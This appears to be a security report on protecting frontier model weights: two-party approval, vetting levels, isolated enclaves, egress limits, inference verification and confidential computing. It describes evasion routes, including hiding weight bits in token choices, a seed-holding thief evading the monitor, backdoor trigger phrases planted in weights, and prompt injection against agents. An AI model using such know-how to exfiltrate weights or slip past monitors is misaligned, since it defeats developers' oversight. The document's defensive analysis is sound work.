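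An agent should have its own account, with an employee who answers for it, and should lose its access rights when its task is finished. If it borrows an engineer's account, investigators can't tell later which of the two opened a file. An attacker who plants instructions in a document the agent reads may also be able to use all of the engineer's access rights. An agent also shouldn't count as the second approver for access to weights. Copies of one model share their weaknesses, so a text that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. A developer that does the same should exclude the login system's code, since a small change there can create new access to everything else.

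### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what an employee who needs access to model weights must do:

1. She proves her identity with a physical security key, a small device that works with her computer.
2. She gives a reason for the request.
3. A second party authorises it at the time she asks.
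4. The system lets her in for a limited period, after which her permission expires automatically.

Requiring a physical key stops a thief who has only a user's password, which people can be tricked into typing on a fake login page. Requiring a reason for the request gives the approver something to check, such as whether the checkpoint the user wants to repair is really broken. Approval must be given at the time of the request, so an earlier approval can't be reused.

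Expiring access shortens the time a stolen account is useful. An engineer with permanent access has it for 8,760 hours a year. If she opens two four-hour sessions a month, she has it for 96 hours, and a thief who breaks into her account at a random moment has about a 1% chance of finding a session open. The thief can wait for the next session, but he has to stay hidden for days or weeks. Anthropic doesn't give the length of its sessions or specify who may act as the second party. It also says it is still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so the written procedure may be stricter than the one in use.

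Anthropic claims only that this control makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. The control belongs to the ASL-3 standard, which covers "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes the employees who go through the four steps, so the standard doesn't promise protection against them.

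The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning. The danger behind ASL-3 is that many people with modest training could use an unguarded model to help them make weapons. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for bypassing the model's safeguards than through theft, and that the relatively few employees who could steal the weights don't change the risk much. This argument is fair for an employee who steals a model for his own use, but weaker for one who publishes the weights, because a single theft would then make the model available to everyone.

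### The SL5 draft and its five staff levels

Thiergart and colleagues plan for a stronger attacker, and their SL5 draft is stricter about who the second person may be. Each developer lists the commands that need two people, especially those that touch its most capable models or the keys protecting them. A custodian at the highest of the draft's five staff levels must help approve any operation on weights. The draft also repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty so that the same two people don't always approve each other's requests.

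The draft allows two ways to enforce the rule. In an approval workflow, a program checks that both people have agreed before it runs the command. This is easy to install, but an administrator who can alter the program can also remove the check. The other way is to split knowledge of a cryptographic key between two custodians, Alice and Bob. The key *K* is a long string of ones and zeros, and *R* is a random string of the same length. Alice keeps *R*, and Bob keeps *K* ⊕ *R*, which is *K* with each digit flipped wherever *R* has a one. Neither string alone reveals anything about *K*, but flipping the digits of Bob's string wherever *R* has a one gives back *K*. An administrator can't bypass Bob's consent, because the key can't be recovered without his string. The machine that joins the two strings holds the whole key for a while, so it needs protection as good as the custodians' own.

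To decide whom to trust as custodians, the draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the most capable models and to critical security systems. Obligations accumulate from one level to the next.

| Level | What the employee agrees to | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Standard confidentiality; acceptance of monitoring | Detailed disclosure form; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months |
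| SenL-2 | The same | The same kinds of checks |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also accepts two-party control and gives notice of travel | Also verified interviews with the employee and referees |
| SenL-5 | Also follows special custodian procedures and accepts restrictions after leaving | Also intensive monitoring of work on the restricted systems; new screening every 13 months |

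Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a SenL-4 engineer or a visiting repairer, needs a SenL-5 escort who stays throughout. Screening custodians at shorter intervals adds little protection, considering how much more they could steal than a SenL-1 employee. Most of the protection comes from the interviews and the monitoring.

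The US government has a similar system for its own staff. Under eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, a federal regulation, agencies sort national security positions into three levels by how much damage the holder could do. The disclosure form in the SL5 draft is also modeled on the government's security clearance form. But a company can check the answers only against records that private employers may lawfully use, and Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting "inherently limited". They leave open whether it can be good enough for SL5 without government help, and how to screen foreign staff equally well. They also ask how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

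*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that the NSA's AI Security Center could help by sharing intelligence about insider threats with AI companies, and that the companies could hire security officers who know how clearance decisions work. Vetting would still be unreliable. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security can't remove the risk from insiders, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. It treats a low number of flagged employees as reassuring if vetting is thorough and deterrence strong. Without good vetting, a low number means very little, because a company that hardly checks its staff will also flag few of them. The paper therefore recommends that developers record how they check people before hiring them for high-risk roles, and that they record every time staff disregard a security rule, whether or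 not anyone meant harm.

Ordinary workplace trouble can also be a warning. NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, says that some kinds of insider crime often follow a long period of resentment or conflict with colleagues, so personnel files can help investigators, but that using the files this way raises serious privacy concerns. A practical objection is that if employees can lose access to the weights for complaining about a manager, they will learn not to complain, and the company will lose the warning.

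### What a second person is worth

Suppose that *n* people can each open the weights alone, and that each has the same chance *p* of being compromised during a year. "Compromised" here covers a spy, an engineer who takes a bribe, and an honest engineer whose account a hacker controls. If the cases are independent, meaning that one person's misfortune tells us nothing about another's, the chance of at least one is

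1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a theft takes two compromised people, we also subtract the chance that there is exactly one:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

Nobody knows the true value of *p*. With 0.5% as an example, the yearly chances are:

| People with access | One compromised person is enough | Two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.11% |

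In this example, requiring a second approver while 40 people have access reduces the risk more than removing access from 30 of them. Doing both works best, because 40 people form 780 pairs and 10 people form only 45. Cutting the list to 10 therefore makes a dangerous pair nearly sixteen times less likely.

Who may approve requests also matters. Suppose the 40 people can only make requests, and five separate custodians can only approve them. A thief then needs at least one compromised person in each group. The chance of that is 18% for the requesters times 2.5% for the custodians, or about 0.45%. Letting requesters pick their own approvers is a mistake, because a corrupt engineer will pick her accomplice. If all 40 people may approve requests and the system picks at random from the other 39, she has a one in 39 chance of getting her accomplice each time she makes a request.

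These figures are too low for most real companies, because people who work together are not independent. Approving requests soon becomes a habit, and a custodian who has approved 500 genuine requests will probably not read the next one carefully. A single compromised engineer may therefore get a bad request approved by an honest custodian. The chance that exactly one of the 40 people is compromised is about 16%. If approvers miss one bad request in ten, the total risk doubles from 1.7% to 3.4%. If they miss half, it rises to nearly 10%.

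If the same team manages everyone's laptops with the same software, a hacker who gets into that software can act as both requester and approver. If the chance of this is 1% per year, the risk for the group of ten rises from 0.11% to about 1.1%. Adding a third or fourth approver whose laptop is managed the same way would barely help. Having custodians confirm requests on a separate device that another team maintains would help more.

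If the head of a project asks a junior colleague to approve his request before a deadline, she may know that she ought to check it and still not dare to. Compromising him is then equivalent to compromising both of them. The approver should therefore work outside the requester's chain of command, and her pay and promotion shouldn't depend on his project finishing on time. She should also be able to refuse a request because it is poorly explained, without having to prove that anything is wrong with it.

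### Who can change the rules

Even an independent approver can lose her job. A chief executive with no access to the weights may be able to replace the custodians within days, or order the login team to remove the second-signature requirement. Such a person has indirect access to the weights, as Saltzer and Schroeder implied with their chain of questions about the imaginary O'Hara.

Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the passage about executives is among the recommendations. It applies once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest access couldn't get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require internal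 rules on use, together with controls or monitoring strong enough to bind all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO".

Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For the same threshold, it promises to keep comprehensive records of important AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and artificial. That could catch an executive, provided that nobody exempts him and he can't switch it off, but it wouldn't stop him from acting. Anthropic also promises that if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the recommendations, and delay development as needed. A chief executive who thinks a rival is only months behind therefore has no such obligation.

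The policy also includes rules for amending it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Publication lets outsiders criticise a change but doesn't let them stop it. For example, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 in the same month that it activated the standard.

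Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a summary every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy itself doesn't state the same requirement for reports about the chief executive, who would be harder to report.

A developer that wanted to bind its executives further could require the board's consent before anyone removes a custodian or shortens the list of protected commands. It could then notify every custodian and wait three days before the change takes effect. It could also give one part of a split key to somebody the chief executive can't dismiss. The chief executive could still decide what to train, what to sell and whom to hire without personally being able to copy the weights, which answers the usual objection that the person responsible for a company must be able to run it. A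 better objection is that these rules move power to the board, whose members may know little about computer security, and to a handful of custodians unknown to the public. Requiring several of these people to agree makes abuse harder, but any arrangement still depends on trusting someone.

### The cost to research, and emergencies

Strict rules take up working time. If 40 people each make two requests a week, and each request takes 20 minutes of waiting and checking, the company loses about 27 of its 1,600 weekly working hours, or less than 2%. Some delays are much more expensive than the average. Suppose a training run on 10,000 rented chips stops at three in the morning and only a direct repair to a checkpoint will restart it. At $2 per chip per hour, every hour spent looking for an approver costs $20,000.

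There isn't much public evidence on how much productivity is lost to strict security. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its new rules for reviewing code had not slowed its engineers significantly, but these rules are much milder than those SL5 would require. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its main research work would lose under extreme security. The roadmap doesn't give a figure. In May the company had doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that the loss varies a good deal with the kind of work.

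Keeping information from colleagues also means that fewer of them can spot mistakes. Anthropic used to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to need tighter limits as the company grows. That may well be right, but the change leaves fewer people able to judge whether the company's account of its own risks is accurate.

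When approval is too slow, people find ways around the rules. An engineer who has to wait half a day for a ten-minute repair will ask for a permanent exception or leave a session open over lunch, and her manager will sympathise. Good interfaces and enough custodians to approve requests therefore improve security as well as convenience. If each of five custodians is reachable 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none is reachable at a given moment is about one in 400, compared with three in ten for a single custodian. But every extra custodian is also one more person who could be bribed, so it is better to spread the existing ones across time zones before appointing many more.

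Some situations can't wait for a second person's approval, even with a well-staffed rota. Under the NIST guidance in the SL5 draft, organisations should consider the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. A fire is the simplest case, and a theft in progress is the most relevant. An engineer who sees weights leaving the network at night should be able to cut the connection without asking anybody.

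Most emergencies of this kind call for stopping something. The policy can therefore let one person on duty halt a job, disconnect a machine or suspend an account, while still requiring two people to open, copy or move the weights. A false alarm then costs money but doesn't expose the weights. The person on duty shouldn't be allowed to delete weights, because a saboteur could use a false alarm to destroy months of work.

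A few repairs will still require somebody to open the file when no approver answers. For these, the company can keep an emergency account, with its password in a sealed envelope or the electronic equivalent. Any use of the account immediately alerts the accountable owner, the head of security and every custodian, and the access ends after an hour. Within a few days, someone who wasn't involved checks what the engineer opened and whether she had an alternative, and the company replaces the password. An attacker may try to create an emergency, for instance by crashing a training run after flooding the custodians' phones with calls, so the reviewer should also ask why nobody could be reached. If engineers use the account every week, the ordinary procedure is too slow and the company should fix it.

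## Keeping weights inside the developer's systems

Approval rules restrain only the people who go through the approval system. A server that answers customers' questions keeps the decrypted weights in memory, so a hacker who takes over the server can read them without a custodian's approval. Developers therefore need controls that still work after an attacker has broken in. Some limit which programs can run near the weights, and others limit how much data can leave. A newer method checks whether outgoing text is what the model would have generated.

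### Letting only signed code run

A digital signature is a short string that someone computes from a program using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single character of the program makes the check fail. If a machine refuses to run unsigned programs, a hacker who breaks in can't simply install their own tools.

Anthropic adopted a mild version of this in 2025. Engineers must sign every change they make to the most sensitive code, and the system that turns source code into finished programs also verifies signatures. Staff computers run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic says only that this list and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". A signature shows whose key approved a program, but the program may still be harmful if a careless reviewer approved it.

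Some evidence suggests that such rules would have helped in past break-ins. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026) analyzes 70 breaches and estimates that three controls could have prevented or seriously impeded more than 65% of them: logins that depend on hardware, a rule that only approved code may run, and a block on all outgoing connections except those on a list. This estimate is one person's judgement in hindsight, and nobody knows how the attackers would have adapted. But all three controls can work even if the defender hasn't found the bug that let the attacker in.

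### The weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues go much further in their SL5 draft. They describe a network on which a company develops, trains and internally uses its most capable models. The network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, though it may link several sites through encrypted lines. The weights are kept in even more isolated enclaves within it. Each enclave stays in one facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave.

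The rule that only tested and signed programs may run in an enclave extends to the small programs on the AI chips. The draft also bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a line, looks at the result and types the next one, because each line would be new, untested code with direct access to the weights. A researcher would have to write her program elsewhere, submit it and wait, so finding a bug could take hours instead of minutes. She could still experiment with untested code in confined environments on the wider network, away from the weights.

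Signing each program separately doesn't control the order in which programs run. A hacker who controls the computer that gives the AI chips their instructions might run harmless, approved operations in an unapproved order that could leak data. The draft suggests that the chips check the order of operations, or that the developer merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify those. Current commercial chips can't prevent such combinations, and hardware features of this kind take years to develop.

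The draft doesn't give a number for the enclave's physical limit on outgoing data. If, for example, a model's weights fill 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the developer wants a thief to need at least 1,000 days to copy them, the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, or about 12 kilobytes a second. At four characters per token, that still allows 250 million tokens of text a day, enough for a thousand researchers to each receive as much text as two novels.

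The draft is written for a laboratory with highly automated research. AI agents read and write far more than people do, so the draft suggests ways to send less across the boundary. The enclave could remove the model's private reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into a summary. The most capable model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out. All of this assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and the developer needs a different control if they aren't.

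#### What the enclave would cost distributed training

The limit most restricts training runs that span several buildings. The computers in each building calculate how the weights should change and send those changes to the other buildings. The changes take up about as much space as the weights themselves. At 1 gigabyte a day, a single exchange for the one-terabyte model would take nearly three years, and a conventional training run requires thousands of exchanges.

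Under the draft, anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the buildings could work around this limit by exchanging drives once a day, or about 90 times in a three-month run. They accept that the rule may make distributed training infeasible. A developer could instead train each model in a single building, but that building's power supply and chips would then limit the size of the run. Thiergart and colleagues are also asking experts whether several encryption devices in a row could make long-distance links safe enough, which might allow a looser rule.

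The enclave is a non-binding proposal in a first draft. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether suitable chips will be available in time. A serious worry is that the enclaves could be ready only after the models that need them. When Anthropic expressed doubts about isolated networks in May, it added that powerful AI might arrive within the same one or two years.

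### Why the size of weights helps the defender

An enclave suits a model that only the developer's own staff use. A commercial service must constantly send text to the public, and a hacker who controls its servers can try to hide other data in that traffic.

Most stolen data is small. A million credit card numbers fit in 16 megabytes, which would hardly show in a large company's traffic. The weights of a leading model are tens of thousands of times larger, so a limit that customers never notice can still hold up a thief. For a given model, the time he needs is

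days = size of weights ÷ (daily traffic × share of traffic that can carry weights)

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a 1-terabyte model and a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic to carry weights would need one day to steal the model, while a thief limited to 0.5% of it would get 5 gigabytes a day and need 200 days. The paper writes the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure works only with gigabytes, since 1,000 gigabits a day would take eight days to carry a terabyte. Elsewhere the paper also assumes 1 terabyte of text a day, which matches the figure in gigabytes.

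Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could cut these times from months to days by compressing the weights.

The limit has to cover all of a developer's servers together. A thief who controlled 10,000 servers would need only 100 megabytes from each, which might look normal on any one of them. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a theft this fast could finish before a person could react. A theft that takes weeks gives the security team a chance to find it, and one that takes years may yield a model that is no longer worth having. Slowing a theft therefore helps most if somebody is looking for it, or if better models appear quickly.

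Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025. At that stage they served largely to detect possible theft through unusual bandwidth use, so that security systems could block the suspicious traffic. Anthropic aims to set the limits so low that even a thief who had compromised much of the company would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting other problems.

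### Fitting answers into fewer bits

A developer that compresses its model's answers can lower the limit without turning customers away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, April 2026) proposed using language models for this compression. Text is easy to compress because a model can predict much of it. If the sender and receiver have the same small model, the sender needs to transmit only what that model fails to predict. With small models tuned to the topic, real chat answers shrank to about 9% of the size of their token codes. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so a tighter limit hinders a thief more than a customer.

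In the most extreme version, a weak model drafts an answer, asks a strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises the draft using the ten bits it gets back. The developer could then set a very tight limit on the strongest model's output while a less valuable model wrote to customers. If a service gave 500 million such answers a day, a thief who controlled every bit the strong model sent would need about 1,600 days to extract a terabyte.

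The researchers tested this with two Claude models, using problems that the stronger one, Opus 4.5, could solve and the weaker one, Haiku 4.5, couldn't. After ten answers from Opus, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Much of the gain seems to have come from Haiku checking its own work. On a test of school mathematics, Haiku solved 23% of the problems with Opus's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a mathematics competition, it did better alone. Opus could also see the correct solution when it replied, which it couldn't do with a real customer's question.

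Ten bits therefore can't yet replace an answer from a strong model. Ordinary compression is closer to practical use, though it requires both copies of the small model to produce exactly the same numbers, because small rounding differences can garble the text. The layered design also assumes that the weaker model is much less dangerous to lose. If a developer thinks both models need extreme protection, it gains little by putting one in front of the other.

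### Checking that the model wrote the answer

The other way to slow a thief is to reduce the share of traffic that can carry weights. A hacker who controls a server could use a secret code to hide a few bits of the weights in the word choices of an ordinary-looking answer sent to an accomplice. A filter for strange text would miss this. Inference verification, a method from Rinberg and colleagues, recomputes the answer and compares it with the original.

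In the earlier example, a text begins "The loan was", and the next word has a probability of 0.6 of being "approved", 0.3 of being "refused" and 0.1 of being "repaid". The server can lay these out on a line from 0 to 1, so that "approved" covers 0 to 0.6, "refused" covers 0.6 to 0.9 and "repaid" covers the rest. It then draws a random number and picks the word at that point, so a draw of 0.72 gives "refused". The number comes from a seed, a starting value from which a computer generates the same "random" sequence every time. A second, trusted server with the same model and seed will also draw 0.72 and pick "refused", so if the customer received "approved", something is wrong.

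Honest servers sometimes produce different words from the same seed, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests a chip is handling at once. If one machine puts the boundary between two words at 0.5999 and another puts it at 0.6001, a draw of 0.6 gives a different word on each. The verifier therefore estimates how likely each word was, given the seed and a little numerical noise, and flags only the words that noise can't easily explain.

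Differences between outputs that occur without tampering are rare enough for this check to be useful, but the rate varies by system. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and found that the answers diverged at about 5% of the points they mapped. With a small Llama model on the researchers' own equipment, the figure was 0.2%. A developer that controls its machines closely can therefore run a stricter check.

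Checking an answer takes less compute than writing one. A model writes one token at a time but can read a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently. The verifier also needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, 460 random answers will include at least one of them with 99% probability, and 12,460 will include at least 100. At an average of 2 kilobytes per answer, 1 terabyte a day is 500 million answers, so the larger sample is about 0.0025% of a day's traffic. A thief who used only one answer in a million would be very hard to find, but at 1 megabyte a day he would need a million days to steal 1 terabyte.

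#### Results and the disputed false-alarm rate

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted how many different tokens the verifier would accept at each position, rather than trying to guess what a thief would do. If the verifier accepts *n* tokens, the choice among them can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. A single acceptable token carries no information, a choice between two carries up to one bit, and a free choice from a whole vocabulary carries up to about 16.

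For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this kept the information a thief could hide below 0.5% of the unrestricted amount, which gives the 200-day figure. That percentage is an upper bound for answers that pass the check, so a real thief would probably get less. But it comes from tests on fairly small models with ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues note that a thief could look for prompts that leave more choices open.

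The paper's abstract puts the false-alarm rate below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%, but its introduction gives 10<sup>−2</sup>%, or 0.01%. For 500-token answers, the first rate would mean up to five false flags per answer and the second about one false flag every 20 answers. The paper's graphs show the rate in per cent, which suggests that the smaller number is right. Up to another 0.5% of tokens are classed as "suspicious", a middle category that doesn't count as a false alarm but may still require someone's attention.

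The 200 days also depend on several assumptions:

- The log contains every answer that leaves, together with its seed, and nobody can alter it.
- The thief can't predict which answers the verifier will check.
- The thief can't choose the seeds, because he could then pick ones that produce the words he wants.
- The verification server runs honest code and doesn't itself become a way out.
- Data leaves only in the text of answers, and not, for example, in the length of the pauses between words.

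These requirements are hard to meet if a hacker already controls part of the company's systems. The verification server is easier to defend than the servers it checks, because it can be slow and simple and needs to send out very little data. Attestation, which is signed evidence of the software a machine is running, could help show that the verification server is running the intended code. But the log has to record what customers actually received, so the machine that keeps it must also be out of the hacker's reach.

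Verification limits how many bits a thief can hide in each token, and compressing the text doesn't change the number of tokens, so combining the two doesn't multiply their benefits. The tighter limit from compression is still useful because it also restricts a thief who has bypassed the verifier.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how many flagged tokens should raise an alarm, and over what period. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr found in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token in the worst category, works badly. Within 250 answers, it raised a false alarm in at least 98% of their test streams with no exfiltration. For one of the models, 250 answers came to about 70,000 tokens, so wrongly flagging even 0.01% of tokens would produce seven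 false flags.

Their own method works like a gambler's purse. The monitor starts with 1 unit of evidence and "bets" before each answer that it will contain a suspicious mismatch, meaning one where the correct word won clearly and rounding is an unlikely excuse. Let *q* be the highest plausible rate of such answers on an honest server, and let *A* be 1 if the next answer has such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor then multiplies its evidence by

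1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *λ* is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets from earlier answers. With *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. If the server is honest and one answer in ten looks suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow.

The alarm goes off at 200. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200 dollars, however long he plays. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that they have set *q* too low, so the total chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, even if the monitor runs for years.

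The tests covered four models and two simulated thieves. The first thief could see the model's probabilities but not the seed. The second also had the seed and hid data only where two words were almost tied, so that the changes looked like rounding errors. The last column shows the fastest rate tested for the second thief, 0.03 to 0.05 bits per token.

| Model | Honest answers with at least one mismatch | Typical number of answers before the alarm, thief without seed | Streams caught within 250 answers, thief with seed |
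|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% |

In the tests, the monitor always caught the thief who lacked the seed, and it never raised a false alarm. Keeping the seed off the machine that chooses the words is therefore very valuable. The thief who had the seed almost completely evaded the monitor on two models whose honest servers often disagree even when the choice isn't close. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

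The guarantee also requires the developer to measure the normal rate of mismatches while it knows that its servers are uncompromised. If a hacker is already tampering with them, the mismatches he causes will be counted as normal. The developer has to measure the rate again when it changes its software, and perhaps when customers start asking different kinds of questions.

A thief whom the monitor missed, extracting 0.03 bits per token from 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, would need almost three years to steal a terabyte of weights. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

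### What can still get through

Encryption keys are the most obvious weakness of any defence that relies on the large size of the weights. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup from a less protected system needs only the key, which is small, to read it. A developer should therefore keep keys in hardware that never releases them, and guard its backups as carefully as the servers that use the weights. Inference verification doesn't stop distillation, because a distiller collects answers that the model really did write.

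Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a disk, and a terabyte drive fits in a pocket. To prevent this, the SL5 draft relies on other measures, such as a two-person rule for protected rooms and interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. But its rules for moving large files make such theft harder to prevent, because some staff would carry drives full of weights between buildings as part of their job. Encryption protects the weights if a drive is lost, but not if the courier has an accomplice with the key.

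An attacker may also not need to remove the weights. They could run the model on the developer's own chips, without the usual filters, and take only a short, valuable answer. Or they could alter the weights, for example so that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. An egress limit detects neither attack, because no unusual amount of data leaves.

Signed code gives only partial protection against such sabotage, because an approved training program will still train on poisoned data. The SL5 draft relies on screening to keep poisoned data out, but says today's methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

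Inference verification catches a hacker's changes to the weights if they are only on the server that customers use, because the verifier's clean copy will produce different words. If the hacker altered the weights before the developer made the verifier's copy, the two servers' outputs will match. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping a tamper-evident list with a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint, so that a server can check a model before loading it. This would reveal a change made after the developer recorded the fingerprint, but not sabotage during training, because the recorded fingerprint would be that of the sabotaged model.

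## Running weights on other people's machines

Egress limits, signed code and verification servers all rely on the developer running the machines, but often somebody else runs them. Anthropic serves many of its customers from data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a bank or ministry may insist on running a model in its own building. The developer's contract can forbid these hosts from copying the weights, but they own the disks, processors and network cables. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that once the weights have left the developer's own servers, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract.

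An egress limit doesn't help much against a host that can switch it off. Without the limit, a one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds to copy to the next rack at 100 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre.

### Trust the host, isolate the model, or refuse

The cheapest choice is to trust the host and audit it. This works on any hardware, and a large cloud company has strong reasons not to steal a customer's model, because if it got caught, other customers would leave and its executives might go to prison. But auditors mostly read logs the host has written, on days the host knows about. A court also can't retrieve a stolen model once the thief has published it, though it can award damages.

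The second choice is to run the model in hardware whose contents the host's administrators can't read. The developer then no longer has to trust every technician who has a password. This requires particular chips and much extra engineering, and a host willing to tamper with the chips may still gain access to the model.

The third option is to keep the model off that host, which alone leaves the host with nothing to copy. But a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere will probably download an open-weight model instead, and the developer loses the sale. A developer that refused every cloud company would also need enough data centres of its own to serve the public, which few have.

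A developer can decide separately for each model and host whether to share the weights and on what terms. It might let a bank run last year's model under contract, require isolated hardware for the current one, and keep an unreleased model on its own machines. The value of the weights matters more than the host's reputation, because a host that would never steal a minor model might be tempted to steal one that could save it billions in research.

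### What isolated hardware does

Even if the weights are encrypted on the host's disks, a running server holds them decrypted in memory, and the host's administrators can copy them from there.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, a software computer inside the real one, and the processor encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to AI chips. The links between the processor and the AI chips, and between the AI chips themselves, are also encrypted, so the weights, prompts and answers stay protected along the whole route.

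Companies therefore also sell the technology for the opposite purpose. According to Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (2026), Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, uses it to hide customers' data from the cloud company and Cohere itself. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak what customers type. A developer that wants to protect weights needs a similar check, because isolation keeps the host out of the program but doesn't stop the program from sending the weights to the host.

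### Releasing the key

The developer can ship encrypted weights to a host it doesn't trust, as long as the key goes only to a program running in isolated hardware. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a draft standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

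The manifest is a file that identifies one set of weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. The model's builder signs it, and so does a "custodian", which here means whoever runs the key-release service, or broker. The conditions include a list of approved measurements. A measurement is a short fingerprint that the hardware computes from the software it has loaded, and changing the software changes the fingerprint. The exchange then goes as follows:

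1. The host loads the encrypted weights and starts the serving program in a confidential virtual machine.
2. The program asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a statement containing the challenge, the program's measurement and the public key. If the manifest requires it, the AI chip supplies evidence as well.
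4. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip's manufacturer, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is the one it just sent, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program has the private key that opens it.

Each item in the signed statement blocks a different attack. The challenge prevents a host from recording valid evidence and replaying it later from an unprotected machine. The temporary key prevents it from passing along evidence from someone else's protected machine and keeping the model key sent in return. The measurement prevents it from changing the serving program to save the weights to disk.

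The broker must also be set up in advance to accept only the real manifest. Otherwise a host could write a manifest that approves its own altered program and sign the result with its own keys, and every signature would be valid.

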